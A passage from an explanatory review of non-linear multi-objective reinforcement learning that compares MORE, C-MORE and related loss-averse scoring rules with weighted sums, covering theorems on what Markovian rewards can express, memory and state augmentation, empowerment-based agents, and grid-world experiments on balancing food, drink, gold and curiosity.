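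It is not a strict ranking either, because a severe shortage in the second need can outweigh the first need's priority. With c₁ = 2, if the first need is at 1 and the second drops to −5, the second has 55 times the weight of the first. When neither shortage is severe, the weight shifts gradually from one need to the other. If the second need stays at 0, its share of the total weight is 12% when the first need is at 0, 50% when it is at 2 and 88% when it is at 4. This is closer to Maslow's own description than the strict rankings that cite him.

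C-MORE can also keep the drone from exploring until its battery is flat. Suppose energy has a constant of 5 and curiosity a constant of 0, and their values are also 5 and 0. Each term is then −1. Unlimited novelty could raise curiosity's term by at most 1, but a fall of 0.7 in the value for energy would lower energy's term by slightly more than 1, so no amount of novelty could offset it. This protection weakens if the value for curiosity falls below its constant. At −3, the possible gain from novelty is 20, enough to offset a fall of 3 in the value for energy. A designer who relies on C-MORE has to make sure that the value for curiosity can't sink that far.

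Al-Husaini and Rolf see two advantages of C-MORE over earlier designs. In Brooks's subsumption architecture, an urgent behaviour can block the others entirely, so the robot misses actions that would serve two needs at once. In other robots, simulated hormones let urgent needs damp less urgent ones more gradually, but the designers wrote the hormone equations by hand. C-MORE keeps the gradual adjustment and derives it from one score. The designer still has to choose the constants without help from the score.

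### Learning the needs separately

Like the other Q-learning agents with several objectives, a MORE agent learns each need's Q-values separately. To act, it uses those values to compute a MORE or C-MORE score for each available action, then picks the action with the highest score.

Suppose one action has Q-values of (1, 3) and another has (1.8, 1.8). The plain sums are 4 and 3.6, so a linear agent takes the first action. The MORE scores are −0.418 and −0.331, so a MORE agent takes the second. If the designer later gives the second need a constant of 2, the scores become −0.736 and −1.387, and the agent can switch to the first action at once because the constant is used only when choosing an action. The stored Q-values may still need further learning if the agent's later behaviour changes too.

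It is less clear whether the agent takes account of what it has already received. In Al-Husaini and Rolf's 2022 equations, each V is the expected sum of discounted future rewards, with no term for past ones, so an agent that uses the score as printed needs some other source of memory. Yet Al-Husaini and Rolf describe the constants as amounts the agent must "accumulate and maintain", and say that MORE gives priority to whichever needs are least satisfied at the moment. They refer to Rolf's 2020 paper for the full algorithm. Smith and colleagues, who set out to reproduce Rolf's food-and-drink experiment as closely as possible, included a record of past reward in their agent's state.

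In the three-tile example, an agent that compares plans by their future values alone makes the same choice however hungry it is. Always eating, worth (1, −0.9), has a MORE score of −2.83, and always drinking, worth (−0.18, 0.2), scores −2.02, so the agent chooses to drink. Now suppose the agent has a food stock of −1 and a drink stock of 1, and adds these to the future values before applying the exponential. The food plan becomes (0, 0.1) and scores −1.90, while the drink plan becomes (−1.18, 1.2) and scores −3.56, so the agent chooses to eat.

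A second limit is that the rule averages over possible outcomes before applying the exponential, as in Vamplew and Foale's scalarised expected return. Suppose one need will end at either 0 or 4, with equal odds. Its Q-value is 2, so its term in the score is −0.135, the same as for a guaranteed 2. Applying the exponential to each outcome first and then averaging would give −0.509, which matches a guaranteed 0.68. The rule therefore doesn't penalise risk within a single need, although it does penalise imbalance between needs.

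### Other curves for gains and losses

Smith and colleagues proposed four alternatives to MORE. They wanted a continuous curve because a designer may not know where to put a threshold, and because an objective rarely matters fully up to some level and not at all above it. They also wanted losses to count more than equal gains, but gains to keep some influence, since an agent that only avoids harm has little practical use. Finally, they wanted each curve to pass through zero, so that an action with a positive score is better than doing nothing.

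In the table, x is the value of one objective. The agent applies the function to each objective, then adds or averages the results.

| Rule | Function | x = −3 | x = −1 | x = 1 | x = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELA | 1 − exp(−x) | −19.09 | −1.72 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| SFELLA | ln(1 + x) above zero, otherwise 1 − exp(−x) | −19.09 | −1.72 | 0.69 | 3.93 |
| LELA | 1 − exp(−x) + x | −22.09 | −2.72 | 1.63 | 51.00 |
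| SEBA, performance objectives | x | −3 | −1 | 1 | 50 |
| SEBA, alignment objectives | −x², for x of zero or less | −9 | −1 | — | — |

ELA (exponential loss aversion) is MORE with 1 added to each term. Adding a constant to every option's score doesn't change which option is best, so the two rules lead to the same choices, as Smith and colleagues confirmed in a test. Both rules limit how much gains in an objective can raise the score. Raising an objective from 5 to 50 adds less than 0.007.

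Smith and colleagues designed SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion) to remove that limit. It matches ELA for losses but uses a logarithm for gains, so the same rise from 5 to 50 is worth 2.14. The two halves meet at zero, where both have a slope of 1. LELA (linear-exponential loss aversion) adds x itself, so each extra unit is worth at least 1, however much the agent already has.

SEBA (squared error based alignment) divides the objectives into two groups. Performance objectives, such as delivering goods, count linearly. Alignment objectives measure harm or deviation from a target and are never positive. SEBA squares them, so it penalises large violations disproportionately. If an alignment objective is the negative distance of a bodily variable from its set point, SEBA's penalty is the same as a homeostatic drive with squared deviations.

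To test how far these rules prevent one need from making up for another, one can calculate how large a surplus in one objective would exactly cancel a given shortage in another. For SEBA, the shortage is in an alignment objective and the surplus is in a performance objective.

| Rule | Shortage of 0.5 | Shortage of 1 | Shortage of 2 | Shortage of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighted sum | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
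| MORE or ELA | 1.05 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| SFELLA | 0.91 | 4.6 | 594 | about 194 million |
| LELA | 0.66 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 21 |
| SEBA | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Only MORE and ELA make some shortages impossible to offset. Since the surplus can add at most 1 to the score, it can't offset a shortage of more than 0.69. SFELLA lets a large enough surplus offset any shortage in principle, but the surplus required soon becomes absurdly large. Under LELA the required surplus grows more slowly, so an agent that could collect large rewards on one objective would run a serious deficit on another. SEBA is the most lenient for small violations. A violation of 0.1 lowers the score by only 0.01, so an agent will commit a slight violation if it can gain anything noticeable by doing so. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that SEBA allows this.

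Whether gains should be limited depends on what the objective stands for. MORE gives almost no value to extra water once there is a large surplus, which seems right, because an agent with fifty times the water it needs is no less thirsty than one with five times. The same limit looks like a defect for money or completed work, since an agent doing moderately well would have almost no reason to do much better. SFELLA suits these objectives better, and Smith and colleagues tested it on one by adding gold to the food-and-drink task. However, the rules other than SEBA apply the same curve to every objective, so a designer who wants an agent to make money and stay hydrated has to decide whether it is worse to limit the gains from money or to leave the gains from water unlimited. The mathematics would allow a different curve for each objective.

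SEBA also needs an alignment measure that reflects the current state. If a robot has knocked over two vases, the measure should be −2 for as long as both are on the floor. Some tasks instead score each change, giving −1 when a vase falls and +1 when the robot picks it up. Squaring turns that +1 into a penalty of 1, so SEBA would penalise the robot for picking up the vase. Smith and colleagues found that their own test tasks scored changes in this way, which broke SEBA's assumption that alignment values are never positive.

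MORE and the four alternatives come from research on small grids with a few discrete actions. *Closing the Intent-to-Behavior Gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (2025) extends designed non-linear rules to continuous robot control, where an action can be any movement within a range. It lets the designer combine objectives with logical operators instead of adding up transformed values. It also points out that an earlier non-linear method for neural networks took the utility function as given, so the designer still had to specify that function, which is the hardest part of the job.

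### Each reward or the long-run value

An agent can apply any of these curves to each reward as it arrives or to the long-run value of each objective. Smith and colleagues described both options in 2021 and chose to transform the Q-values. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a short review of the field, requires a non-linear utility function to be applied to the rewards the agent accumulates, not to the reward at each time step.

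Applying ELA to the total gives different results from applying it to each reward, because its curve penalises one large loss more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Without discounting, suppose an agent loses 3 units of something and then regains them. The long-run total is zero, so ELA gives a score of zero. Applied to each reward, ELA gives −19.09 for the loss and 0.95 for the recovery, or −18.14 altogether. Now suppose the agent loses 1 unit three times and regains nothing. Transforming the total gives −19.09, while transforming each reward gives only −5.15. Transforming each reward therefore gives the wrong priorities for needs that run down gradually, because it makes the agent avoid sudden losses, even temporary ones, more strongly than a slow drain.

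Like the weighted sum, transforming each reward has the advantage of giving the agent an ordinary Markov decision process. But it brings back the problem with the three tiles. ELA turns a step on the food tile into 0.00099, a step on the drink tile into 0.00164 and a step in the middle into −0.0020. These values stay the same however hungry or thirsty the agent becomes, so it goes to the drink tile and stays there.

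If the designer records food and drink in units a hundred times smaller, every reward in the task becomes a hundred times larger. The transformed reward is then about −8,101 for eating, −4.18 for drinking and −0.21 for standing in the middle. The agent therefore stands in the middle, even though the tiles and resources are the same as before.

### Units, zero points and constants

Transforming the long-run value doesn't remove the dependence on units. In the first example, with values of (1, 3), the first need was more urgent. Measuring that need in units a tenth the size changes the values to (10, 3). Raising it by the same physical amount as before, now 10 units, gains less than 0.0001, while raising the second need by 1 still gains 0.031. The change of unit has therefore made the second need more urgent.

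A weighted sum also depends on units, but if a change of units multiplies a value by ten, the designer can divide its weight by ten and get the same agent. In MORE, the correction has to be a factor that multiplies the value inside the exponential. C-MORE's constants can't make this correction because they shift a value without rescaling it. If a value of 1 becomes 10 in the new units, subtracting 9 restores the 1. But if the agent then loses half its supply, the rescaled value falls by 5 and the weight on the need grows 148-fold. In the original units, the value would have fallen by 0.5 and the weight would have grown by a factor of 1.6.

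Smith and colleagues included such a factor for each objective in their 2021 formulas, but left it at 1 in their tests. They designed the curves for inputs mostly between −3 and 3, and noted that the values in their test tasks varied far more widely. They propose scaling each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1, possibly with a learning rule that keeps adjusting the scale. This would stop one objective from dominating merely because its numbers are large. But the average size of a reward is a poor guide to how much of it the agent can safely lose, so this method could put a rare toxin and a common snack on the same scale.

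The discount factor also changes the scale of the values. At γ = 0.9, standing in the middle for ever is worth (−0.01, −0.01). Without any record of past reward, MORE scores drinking for ever slightly higher, at −2.016 against −2.020 for the middle. At γ = 0.99, the values of both plans are ten times larger, and MORE scores the middle higher, at −2.21 against −6.18. Raising γ to make the agent plan further ahead therefore also makes it far more averse to imbalance.

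A need's priority also depends on where its zero is set. Adding 2 to every value of a need has the same effect as lowering its C-MORE constant by 2, so measuring charge from empty gives it a different priority from measuring it from half full, even if the constants are left at zero in both cases. SEBA avoids this for performance objectives because its curve for them is a straight line. Its alignment objectives have a natural zero, the point at which nothing is wrong.

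In 2021, Al-Husaini and Rolf criticised weighted sums, rankings and another hierarchical method for depending heavily on the exact reward values a designer chooses. They reported that the modified MORE coped adequately in every case they tried, but the rule can still depend on those values, because a constant of 5 represents half as much energy if the rewards for energy double. In their 2022 work on curiosity, they gave the survival needs a constant of 5 and curiosity a constant of 0, and they acknowledge that they tried only a limited range of constants. They also set the coefficients of the novelty reward by hand, choosing one specifically to put novelty on roughly the same scale as the other rewards.

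## Can a single reward express balanced needs, and at what cost?

MORE and the other soft-minimum rules score an agent's long-run totals, and such a score can't be split into the separate scores for each step that ordinary Q-learning needs. A designer can often restore that split and train the agent on a single reward, but only by changing what counts as the agent's state, which has drawbacks.

### Why the usual recursion fails

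In Vamplew and Foale's two-step example, the first reward is randomly (4, 0) or (0, 4), and the agent chooses the second. The score is the smaller of the two components' totals. Each reward scores 0 on its own. The Bellman equation adds the value of each step to the value of what follows, so it would value every plan at 0. But one reward of each kind totals (4, 4) and scores 4, so the utility of the total is not the sum of the utilities of the individual rewards.

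The best second choice therefore depends on what has already happened, so the agent needs a memory. With an equally weighted sum, each reward would be worth 4 regardless of what came before it.

Linear and non-linear utilities also behave differently when averaged over runs. *AETDICE* (2026) notes that linear utility commutes with the expectation, meaning that the utility of the expected return equals the expected utility, while non-linear utility does not. Suppose the agent without a memory picks (4, 0) with probability p. Its average totals are 2 + 4p and 6 − 4p. The utility of the expected return is the smaller of these totals, which is 2 when p is 0 or 1 and rises to 4 when p is 1/2. The expected utility of the return is 2 for every p.

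One task can require several such scores. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that assigns three employees to three tasks with toxic substances over 30 days. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day, and more gradually around a total of 400 in a month. On the most toxic task, the most skilled employee absorbs about 17.5 a day, which is safe for a day but adds up to 525 over the month. The next most skilled employee could take over on some days, but would absorb about 28 on each, which is above the daily level where harm rises steeply. A daily score and a monthly score therefore favour different rotas, and a responsible employer needs both scores.

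### What a reward cannot express if the state stays the same

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several objectives. They proved that a single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can reproduce such a rule's ranking of all policies only if a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards can too. The result assumes that policies use only the current state and that the states, actions, transitions and discount factor stay fixed.

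The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return under any Markovian reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. If two policies have the same expected return on every objective, the rule must rank them equally, so the new reward must give them equal returns. The new reward's return is therefore a linear function of the frequencies that changes only when the return on at least one objective changes, and any such function is a weighted sum of the returns on those objectives.

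The two-step example shows the same thing. Under any Markovian reward, the agent's expected return is linear in p, so it is either highest at p = 0 or p = 1 or the same for every p. No Markovian reward can therefore make the coin toss the only best policy, even though the smaller average total is highest in the middle of the range.

A Markovian reward cannot express strict rankings, thresholds or the strict minimum, except in degenerate cases. For example, it can express the minimum if the same objective is always the worst met. MORE's score is non-linear, so a Markovian reward cannot express it either when at least two needs can vary independently.

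Rewards can express much more if they only have to make the desired policy optimal, without ranking all the others. An appendix to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows how to do this for any deterministic policy by giving a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. But a designer who can write down that reward already knows the policy. Skalse and Abate add that learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. The easier standard also doesn't help much with balanced needs, because the best policy often requires memory or randomness.

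A separate theorem covers rules that apply a curve to each run's total reward, as the expected utility of the return does. If two Markovian rewards rank every conceivable run in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, the totals under one equal the totals under the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by a constant. So if one reward gives each run a total of G, no other Markovian reward can give each run a total of −exp(−G), the curve MORE uses.

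The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a discount factor of exactly 0.5, which gives the steps of a run weights of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. By choosing which of two things to do at each step, an agent can split the total weight between them in any proportion, much as binary digits can represent any fraction. The possible runs therefore fill the whole line between the two extremes. Both rewards are linear along that line, so the relationship between them cannot be curved.

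Skalse and Abate point out an exception. If the environment branches like a tree, so that only one path leads to each end point, the state already contains the history, and a designer can attach any score to the end points.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reports a more general condition from earlier work. A Markovian reward can represent preferences over policies if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which are standard conditions for rational choice under risk, and a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, the fifth requires an event at the start of a run to add the same amount of value whatever follows it. Scoring each run by its smaller total violates this, because an initial (4, 0) is worth more if (0, 4) comes next. Applying the same rule to totals averaged over runs violates independence, one of the original four axioms. Independence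 implies that a coin toss between two equally good plans is no better than either plan, but in the two-step example the coin toss doubles the score. Adding memory can fix the violation of temporal γ-indifference but not that of independence.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a proof by Shuwa Miura that even multi-dimensional rewards cannot specify certain sets of acceptable policies.

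### Needs with different discount factors

Even a weighted sum can require memory if some needs are more short-term than others. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two values:

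| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to start working tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proved that no combined Markovian preference avoids this problem for arbitrary needs. The proof assumes the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and three further conditions: the agent's preferences about tomorrow don't change when tomorrow comes, the agent is indifferent between two plans if every need is equally well served by both, and every need affects the agent's overall preferences. If two plans start with the same action, we can discount the difference between them separately for each need and then add the results, or add first and then discount the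 sum. The two results agree for all plans only if every need has the same discount factor.

The remedy is to multiply each need's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before starting work is then worth 2.68, and working at once is worth 2.70, so the agent goes to work.

This requires only one extra number per need, but it works poorly for bodily needs. Suppose pain has a discount factor of 0.5 and hunger 0.9, and both start with equal weights. After ten steps, pain's weight is about 0.3% of hunger's, although a new injury would be just as urgent as an old one. Pitis recognises that the agent's first plan governs everything it does later, and suggests moving the weights part of the way back to their starting values at each step. The agent then loses some consistency but doesn't permanently neglect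 its short-term needs.

### What a memory costs

A soft minimum requires the agent to remember more, usually through an augmented state that includes its past rewards. After 100 steps on the three tiles, an agent could have any of about 5,000 different pairs of totals. Discounting increases this number because the totals then also depend on the order of the rewards. The learner has to round the totals or generalise across them.

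The agent also has to know how much time has passed. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier work on multi-objective Q-learning overlooked this. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward received after 20 steps counts for only about 12% of its value. An agent may therefore be able to make up a shortage early in a run but not the same shortage later, so the best action can depend on the time.

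*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes reward machines, which determine the reward from a few relevant events they keep track of. For the two-step example, a machine would only have to record which reward came first, but a stock of food with hundreds of possible levels needs a much larger machine. Standard reward machines also output fixed numbers, so they can't represent noisy rewards, while stochastic ones can.

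An agent with an augmented state must keep receiving rewards after training, which can be hard to arrange. Vamplew and Foale note that robots learning to fold clothes or handle fluids may get their rewards from thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment that won't be present when the robots are put to use. The agent could learn to predict the missing rewards, but in the two-step example it would predict the average, (2, 2), for the first step. The agent couldn't tell from this which resource it lacked, so it would average 2 again. If it could also choose a guaranteed (3, 3), it would do better to take that. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training the agent on predicted rewards from the start if the real ones will be unavailable later.

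Averaging rewards can also lead an agent to choose the worse action during learning. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues tested a choice between two actions, where utility was twice the first reward minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both outcomes have a utility of 9. The other always gives (8, −3, −3), with a utility of 7. But Q-learning stores the average of the first action's outcomes, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5. At learning rates of up to 0.7, the agent ended up preferring the worse action in all but one trial. MORE also averages outcomes before it applies its exponential, so it has the same weakness if the designer cares about each run.

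*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the designer cares about averages over many runs. In its Space Traders task, a spaceship delivers goods to another planet and returns with the payment. On each leg it can take a slow route that always succeeds, a faster one that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleporter that takes no time but succeeds only 85% of the time. The agent has to be as quick as possible while succeeding in at least 88% of runs. The best policy is to go out by the faster route and come back by the slow one, which takes 14.5 units of time on average. Taking the same two routes in the opposite order succeeds just as often but takes 19.9.

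Multi-objective Q-learning with an augmented state found the best policy in only 1 of 20 trials. In 13 of the others it settled on the reverse, taking the slow route out and the faster route back. This happens because a ship that reaches the other planet has the same record whether or not it took a risk on the way. From there the faster route back meets the 88% threshold, so the agent always takes it, and it can only stay above the threshold overall by taking the slow route out. To choose correctly, the agent would have to account for ships lost on the way out in other runs.

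When Ding and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate to zero, learning became more stable, but all 20 trials settled on the reverse policy. They then tried three remedies, all with a falling learning rate. The table shows how many of 20 trials found the best policy. A dash means they reported no such test.

| Method | Original task | Extra stop on the faster route out | Time costs of the two legs swapped |
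|---|---|---|---|
| Original Q-learning | 0 | – | – |
| Penalty for losing the ship | 20 | 0 | – |
| Statistics from all runs | 20 | – | 0 |
| Choosing a whole policy in advance | 20 | 20 | 19 |

The penalty worked only when it fell on the step where the agent took the risk. The statistics included exploratory moves, so they underestimated how often the agent's intended policy would succeed. Choosing a whole policy in advance works because the agent compares complete policies, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Space Traders has 9, and a task with ten states and three actions in each would have 59,049.

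These results come from a task that combined a hard threshold with a requirement on the average over runs, so they don't show that Q-learning fails with every non-linear rule in a random environment. Ding and colleagues say that much earlier work doesn't involve this combination. An agent that has to balance food and drink within each run doesn't need to know what happened in other runs.

### Making the stocks part of the state

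Keramati and Gutkin's drive-reduction reward avoids some of these costs, because the agent's internal levels are already part of its state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, worked out how far this approach extends. They add the agent's stocks to its state and let f be a function that scores them. Without discounting, the reward for each step is

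reward = f(stocks after) − f(stocks before)

The intermediate scores cancel over a run, as they do for the drive. In the two-step example, f is the smaller of the two stocks. If the first reward is (4, 0), the smaller stock is still 0, so the agent earns nothing. A second (4, 0) also earns nothing, but (0, 4) raises the smaller stock to 4 and earns 4. An ordinary Q-learner can therefore learn the right choice from one number per step. Ávila Pires and colleagues note that drive reduction is the same construction, with f as the negative of the drive.

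This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which take the definition of the state as fixed. Whether one reward is enough therefore depends partly on what counts as state. Stocks such as charge are natural to include because a robot can measure them directly, but it would have to keep its own record of completed work or a person's approval.

Discounting restricts the result. For an f applied to discounted totals, Ávila Pires and colleagues require that

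f(γ × stocks) = α × f(stocks) + (1 − α) × f(0)

for some fixed α between 0 and 1. In endless tasks, their guarantee also requires a limit on how steep f can be. The smaller of two stocks qualifies, because shrinking both by 10% shrinks the smaller by 10%. So does the straight-line distance from a set point. The squared distance satisfies the equation but gets steeper without limit, so the guarantee covers it only in tasks of limited length. MORE's exponential doesn't satisfy the equation. No single reward can therefore reproduce MORE on discounted totals, even with the stocks in the state.

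A designer can get around this by scoring the agent's actual levels at every step instead of its discounted total. Keramati and Gutkin's agent minimises the discounted sum of its later drives, and the algebra behind that result works for any bounded score of the levels, including one with MORE's exponential. Scoring every step is usually a better goal for needs, since an agent can die of thirst before it reaches a good final total. It also solves part of the toxicity problem, because one reward can penalise both each day's dose and the month's running total, as long as the state includes that total.

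A record of a single run can't help with a requirement on the average over all runs. Ávila Pires and colleagues proved that their conversion works only for rules that score each run and then average the scores. Another exception they give matters for survival. This rule rejects any policy with any chance of a negative total and treats all rejected policies as equally bad. A large penalty for death approximates this rule, but an agent would still accept a small enough risk for a large enough gain. Hamidi and Deacon's objection that one reward can't express a lethal limit is therefore right if the limit is absolute. Ávila Pires and colleagues show that methods that learn the whole distribution of possible totals can handle such a rule in undiscounted tasks of limited length.

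The designer still has to choose f. Ávila Pires and colleagues argue that this is easier than designing a reward directly, because the reward follows from f. They also trained one neural network to reach a range of chosen scores in the video game Pong, using the starting stock to set the target.

### An agent without a reward

*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) proposes dropping the reward. The paper's Self-Preserving Agent has a model of its own physiology, including states such as death that it can never leave. For each goal, it predicts where and when it will end up and how its internal levels will change on the way. It then chooses the sequence of goals that most increases its empowerment.

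Empowerment measures how much control the agent's actions give it over its future. If chance plays no part, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment, and a dead agent, which can reach only one, has none. A low battery reduces the number of places a robot can reach, so the robot has a reason to recharge early even without a reward for charging. The designer also doesn't have to decide how to weight food against drink, because running out of either would remove the agent's options.

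All of this depends on how the body is modelled. In the three-tile example, a shortage can't kill the agent. The agent can reach three tiles in one step from the middle but only two from either end, so maximising one-step empowerment would keep it in the middle while both its stocks ran down.

Whether such an agent has no reward depends partly on how "reward" is defined, since the agent still maximises a number. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes empowerment as a universal utility that defines an intrinsic reward. Ringstrom does remove the need for a designer to specify a reward.

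Empowerment also differs in substance from an ordinary reward, because it depends on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Skalse and Abate studied tasks of this type, such as always being able to return to the starting point. They proved that an ordinary reward can express such a task in any one environment, but that no single reward can express it in all environments, except in trivial cases. If a robot must always be able to get back to its charger, a designer using ordinary rewards has to work out for each new building which places are too far away. Ringstrom's agent could work this out for itself if it had an accurate model of the building and of its own battery.

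## Tests against weighted sums

Researchers have tested several non-linear rules against weighted sums in simulation, and the non-linear rules have usually done better. In some of the tasks, no fixed weights could have worked. In others, the researchers chose the non-linear rule's settings with some care but don't report tuning the weighted sum, which might have done better with different weights.

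### Food and drink

In *The Need for MORE* (2020), Rolf tested MORE on the three tiles. Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment as closely as they could and added SFELLA to the comparison. They ran 100 trials of 20,000 steps and measured the agents over the last 5,000 steps of each, when behaviour had settled and fewer than one action in 200 was random.

The linear agent weighted both needs equally and settled on one resource, as expected from the tile values. MORE and SFELLA kept switching between resources. The last column gives the figures for a simple cycle of one step eating and five steps drinking.

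| | MORE | SFELLA | Eight-step round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on drink tile | 56.3% | 56.9% | 62.5% |
| Time on food tile | 10.6% | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Time on middle tile | 33.1% | 32.3% | 25% |
| Drink gained per 1,000 steps | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1.0 |
| Food gained per 1,000 steps | 0.11 | 0.20 | 1.0 |

These shares fit the tile values. In every 100 steps, MORE gains 1.06 units of food by eating and loses about 1.05 while drinking or crossing, which leaves a very small surplus. (In a later passage, Smith and colleagues swap the rewards for food and drink. With those values MORE would have lost about 8 units of food per 1,000 steps, so the passage must be a slip.)

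Both agents avoid the linear agent's mistake, but neither balances the needs very well. MORE's food grows about a ninth as fast as it does with the simple round. MORE also spends more time in the middle than it needs to. A visit to the food tile requires only two crossings, so the 10.6% of its time that it spends eating can account for at most 21.2% in the middle. It spends another 12% or so of its total time waiting there or turning back. MORE's food rose on average, but it was probably falling slowly in a fair number of runs. The t-value that Smith and colleagues report for the difference in food implies that runs varied by roughly 0.2 units per 1,000 steps, about twice MORE's average gain.

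Equal weights are a fair choice here, because every fixed weighting either keeps the agent on one tile or makes it indifferent between tiles. The experiment therefore shows that a soft minimum has a real advantage over weighted sums. It doesn't show that a soft minimum is the best alternative, since a simple threshold on the stock of food also makes the agent switch between these tiles.

### Adding gold

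Smith and colleagues then added a tile with gold, which stands for something useful that the agent doesn't need. Each step on that tile uses 0.018 food and 0.09 drink, and the agent never loses gold it has collected. They expected SFELLA to collect more gold than MORE, because SFELLA's curve keeps rising as gains grow, while MORE's flattens out.

At 0.1 gold per step, SFELLA and MORE hardly differed. Each spent about 4 of the last 5,000 steps on the gold tile, so few that random actions could account for much of them. Smith and colleagues then doubled the value repeatedly, up to 1.6, and ran ten trials at each level. At 1.6, SFELLA spent 258.4 steps on gold and MORE spent 40. They report that SFELLA collected 413.4 more units than MORE, but that figure appears to be SFELLA's total (258.4 × 1.6). MORE's 40 steps yield 64 units, so the difference would be about 349.

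MORE visited the gold tile most often when it gave 0.2 or 0.4 per step, and less often when it gave more. With larger amounts, the agent reaches the flat part of its curve in fewer visits.

SFELLA gave up about 2 units each of food and drink per 1,000 steps to gain roughly 83 units of gold. Smith and colleagues call this a small compromise, and it is small relative to the gold, but an agent with a real body could not have kept it up. To replace the food and drink used by one step on the gold tile, an agent must eat for about 5.2 steps and drink for about 28. Even with no travel time, it can spend at most 2.9% of its steps on gold before food or drink starts to run down, and SFELLA spent 5.2%.

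The agent's memory also understates its accumulated losses. Its record of past rewards fades by 1% per step, so a steady loss of 0.002 per step never appears as a shortage of more than about 0.2. SFELLA's exponential penalty is still mild at that level. Over the last 5,000 steps the agent lost about 10 units each of food and drink, but its record showed only a slight shortage of both. A longer memory would have increased the penalty, and it is unclear how much of SFELLA's advantage would have remained.

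Smith and colleagues omit the linear agent from their plots for this task, saying its totals were much more unequal. With equal weights and gold yielding 1.6, a step on the gold tile is worth 1.492, compared with 0.01 for a step on the food tile. A linear agent would therefore stay on the gold tile forever and lose 90 units of drink per 1,000 steps.

### Curiosity against survival

Al-Husaini and Rolf tested C-MORE on the conflict between exploring and staying alive, using one grid of 7 by 7 squares and another of 7 by 20. The agent starts in an enclosed corner with a few modest resources. Better ones lie further away, among squares that drain its energy or damage its body. Every move uses 0.1 energy. The agent also receives a third reward, for novelty, based on how rarely it has visited a square.

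In two of the four cases, the researchers added energy and physical integrity together, so the agent had only one survival need to balance against curiosity. In the other two, they kept all three objectives separate. They ran each method ten times for 100,000 steps, returning the agent to its starting corner every 100 steps on the small grid and every 250 on the large one. C-MORE's constants were 5 for survival needs and 0 for curiosity. The table shows the share of steps on which the total for each objective was significantly negative.

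| Case | Objective | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small grid, survival needs combined | Survival | 43.77% | 1.07% |
| | Curiosity | 22.96% | 3.38% |
| 2. Small grid, separate needs | Energy | 96.54% | 1.74% |
| | Physical integrity | 6.82% | 1.38% |
| | Curiosity | 3.24% | 2.00% |
| 3. Large grid, survival needs combined | Survival | 91.37% | 2.15% |
| | Curiosity | 2.40% | 2.98% |
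| 4. Large grid, separate needs | Energy | 96.75% | 9.89% |
| | Physical integrity | 57.52% | 2.17% |
| | Curiosity | 2.54% | 2.73% |

On the small grid, C-MORE also found the three best resources faster and more consistently than the linear agent. On the large grid, the two agents found resources about equally well, although the linear agent had trouble reaching the third. Al-Husaini and Rolf conclude that designers should treat curiosity as a separate objective instead of adding it to the other rewards.

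The gap is very large, but the comparison is hard to interpret because Al-Husaini and Rolf don't report the linear agent's weights or any attempt to tune them. C-MORE's constants prioritize survival. If the linear weights were equal, only C-MORE had been given the right priorities.

The curiosity reward itself is also a puzzle. The printed formula is

curiosity reward = 5 × arctan(6N × (1 − n/t) + 15)

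where N is the number of squares, n is the number of visits to the current square and t is the number of steps so far. Since n/t lies between 0 and 1, the quantity inside the arctan is never below 15. On the small grid the reward can therefore range only from about 7.52, for a square the agent has never left, to 7.84, for one it has hardly visited. An agent rewarded this way would get almost nothing extra for exploring. A linear agent with equal weights would do best to find the square that gives 3 units of both energy and physical integrity and stay there until the next reset, which is the opposite of what Al-Husaini and Rolf observed. The curiosity total could also never be negative, yet the table shows negative totals for every agent.

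The program therefore probably used a different formula from the one in the paper, perhaps with 15 − 6N × n/t inside the arctan. The agent would then get about 7.3 on a square with an average number of visits and about −7.8 on one where it spent half its time. This would fit the negative totals and explain why the linear agent kept wandering while its energy drained away. Staying on the best square would bring in 6 − 7.8, or about −1.8 per step, while wandering would bring in about 7. Cutting the weight on curiosity to a third would make staying the better choice.

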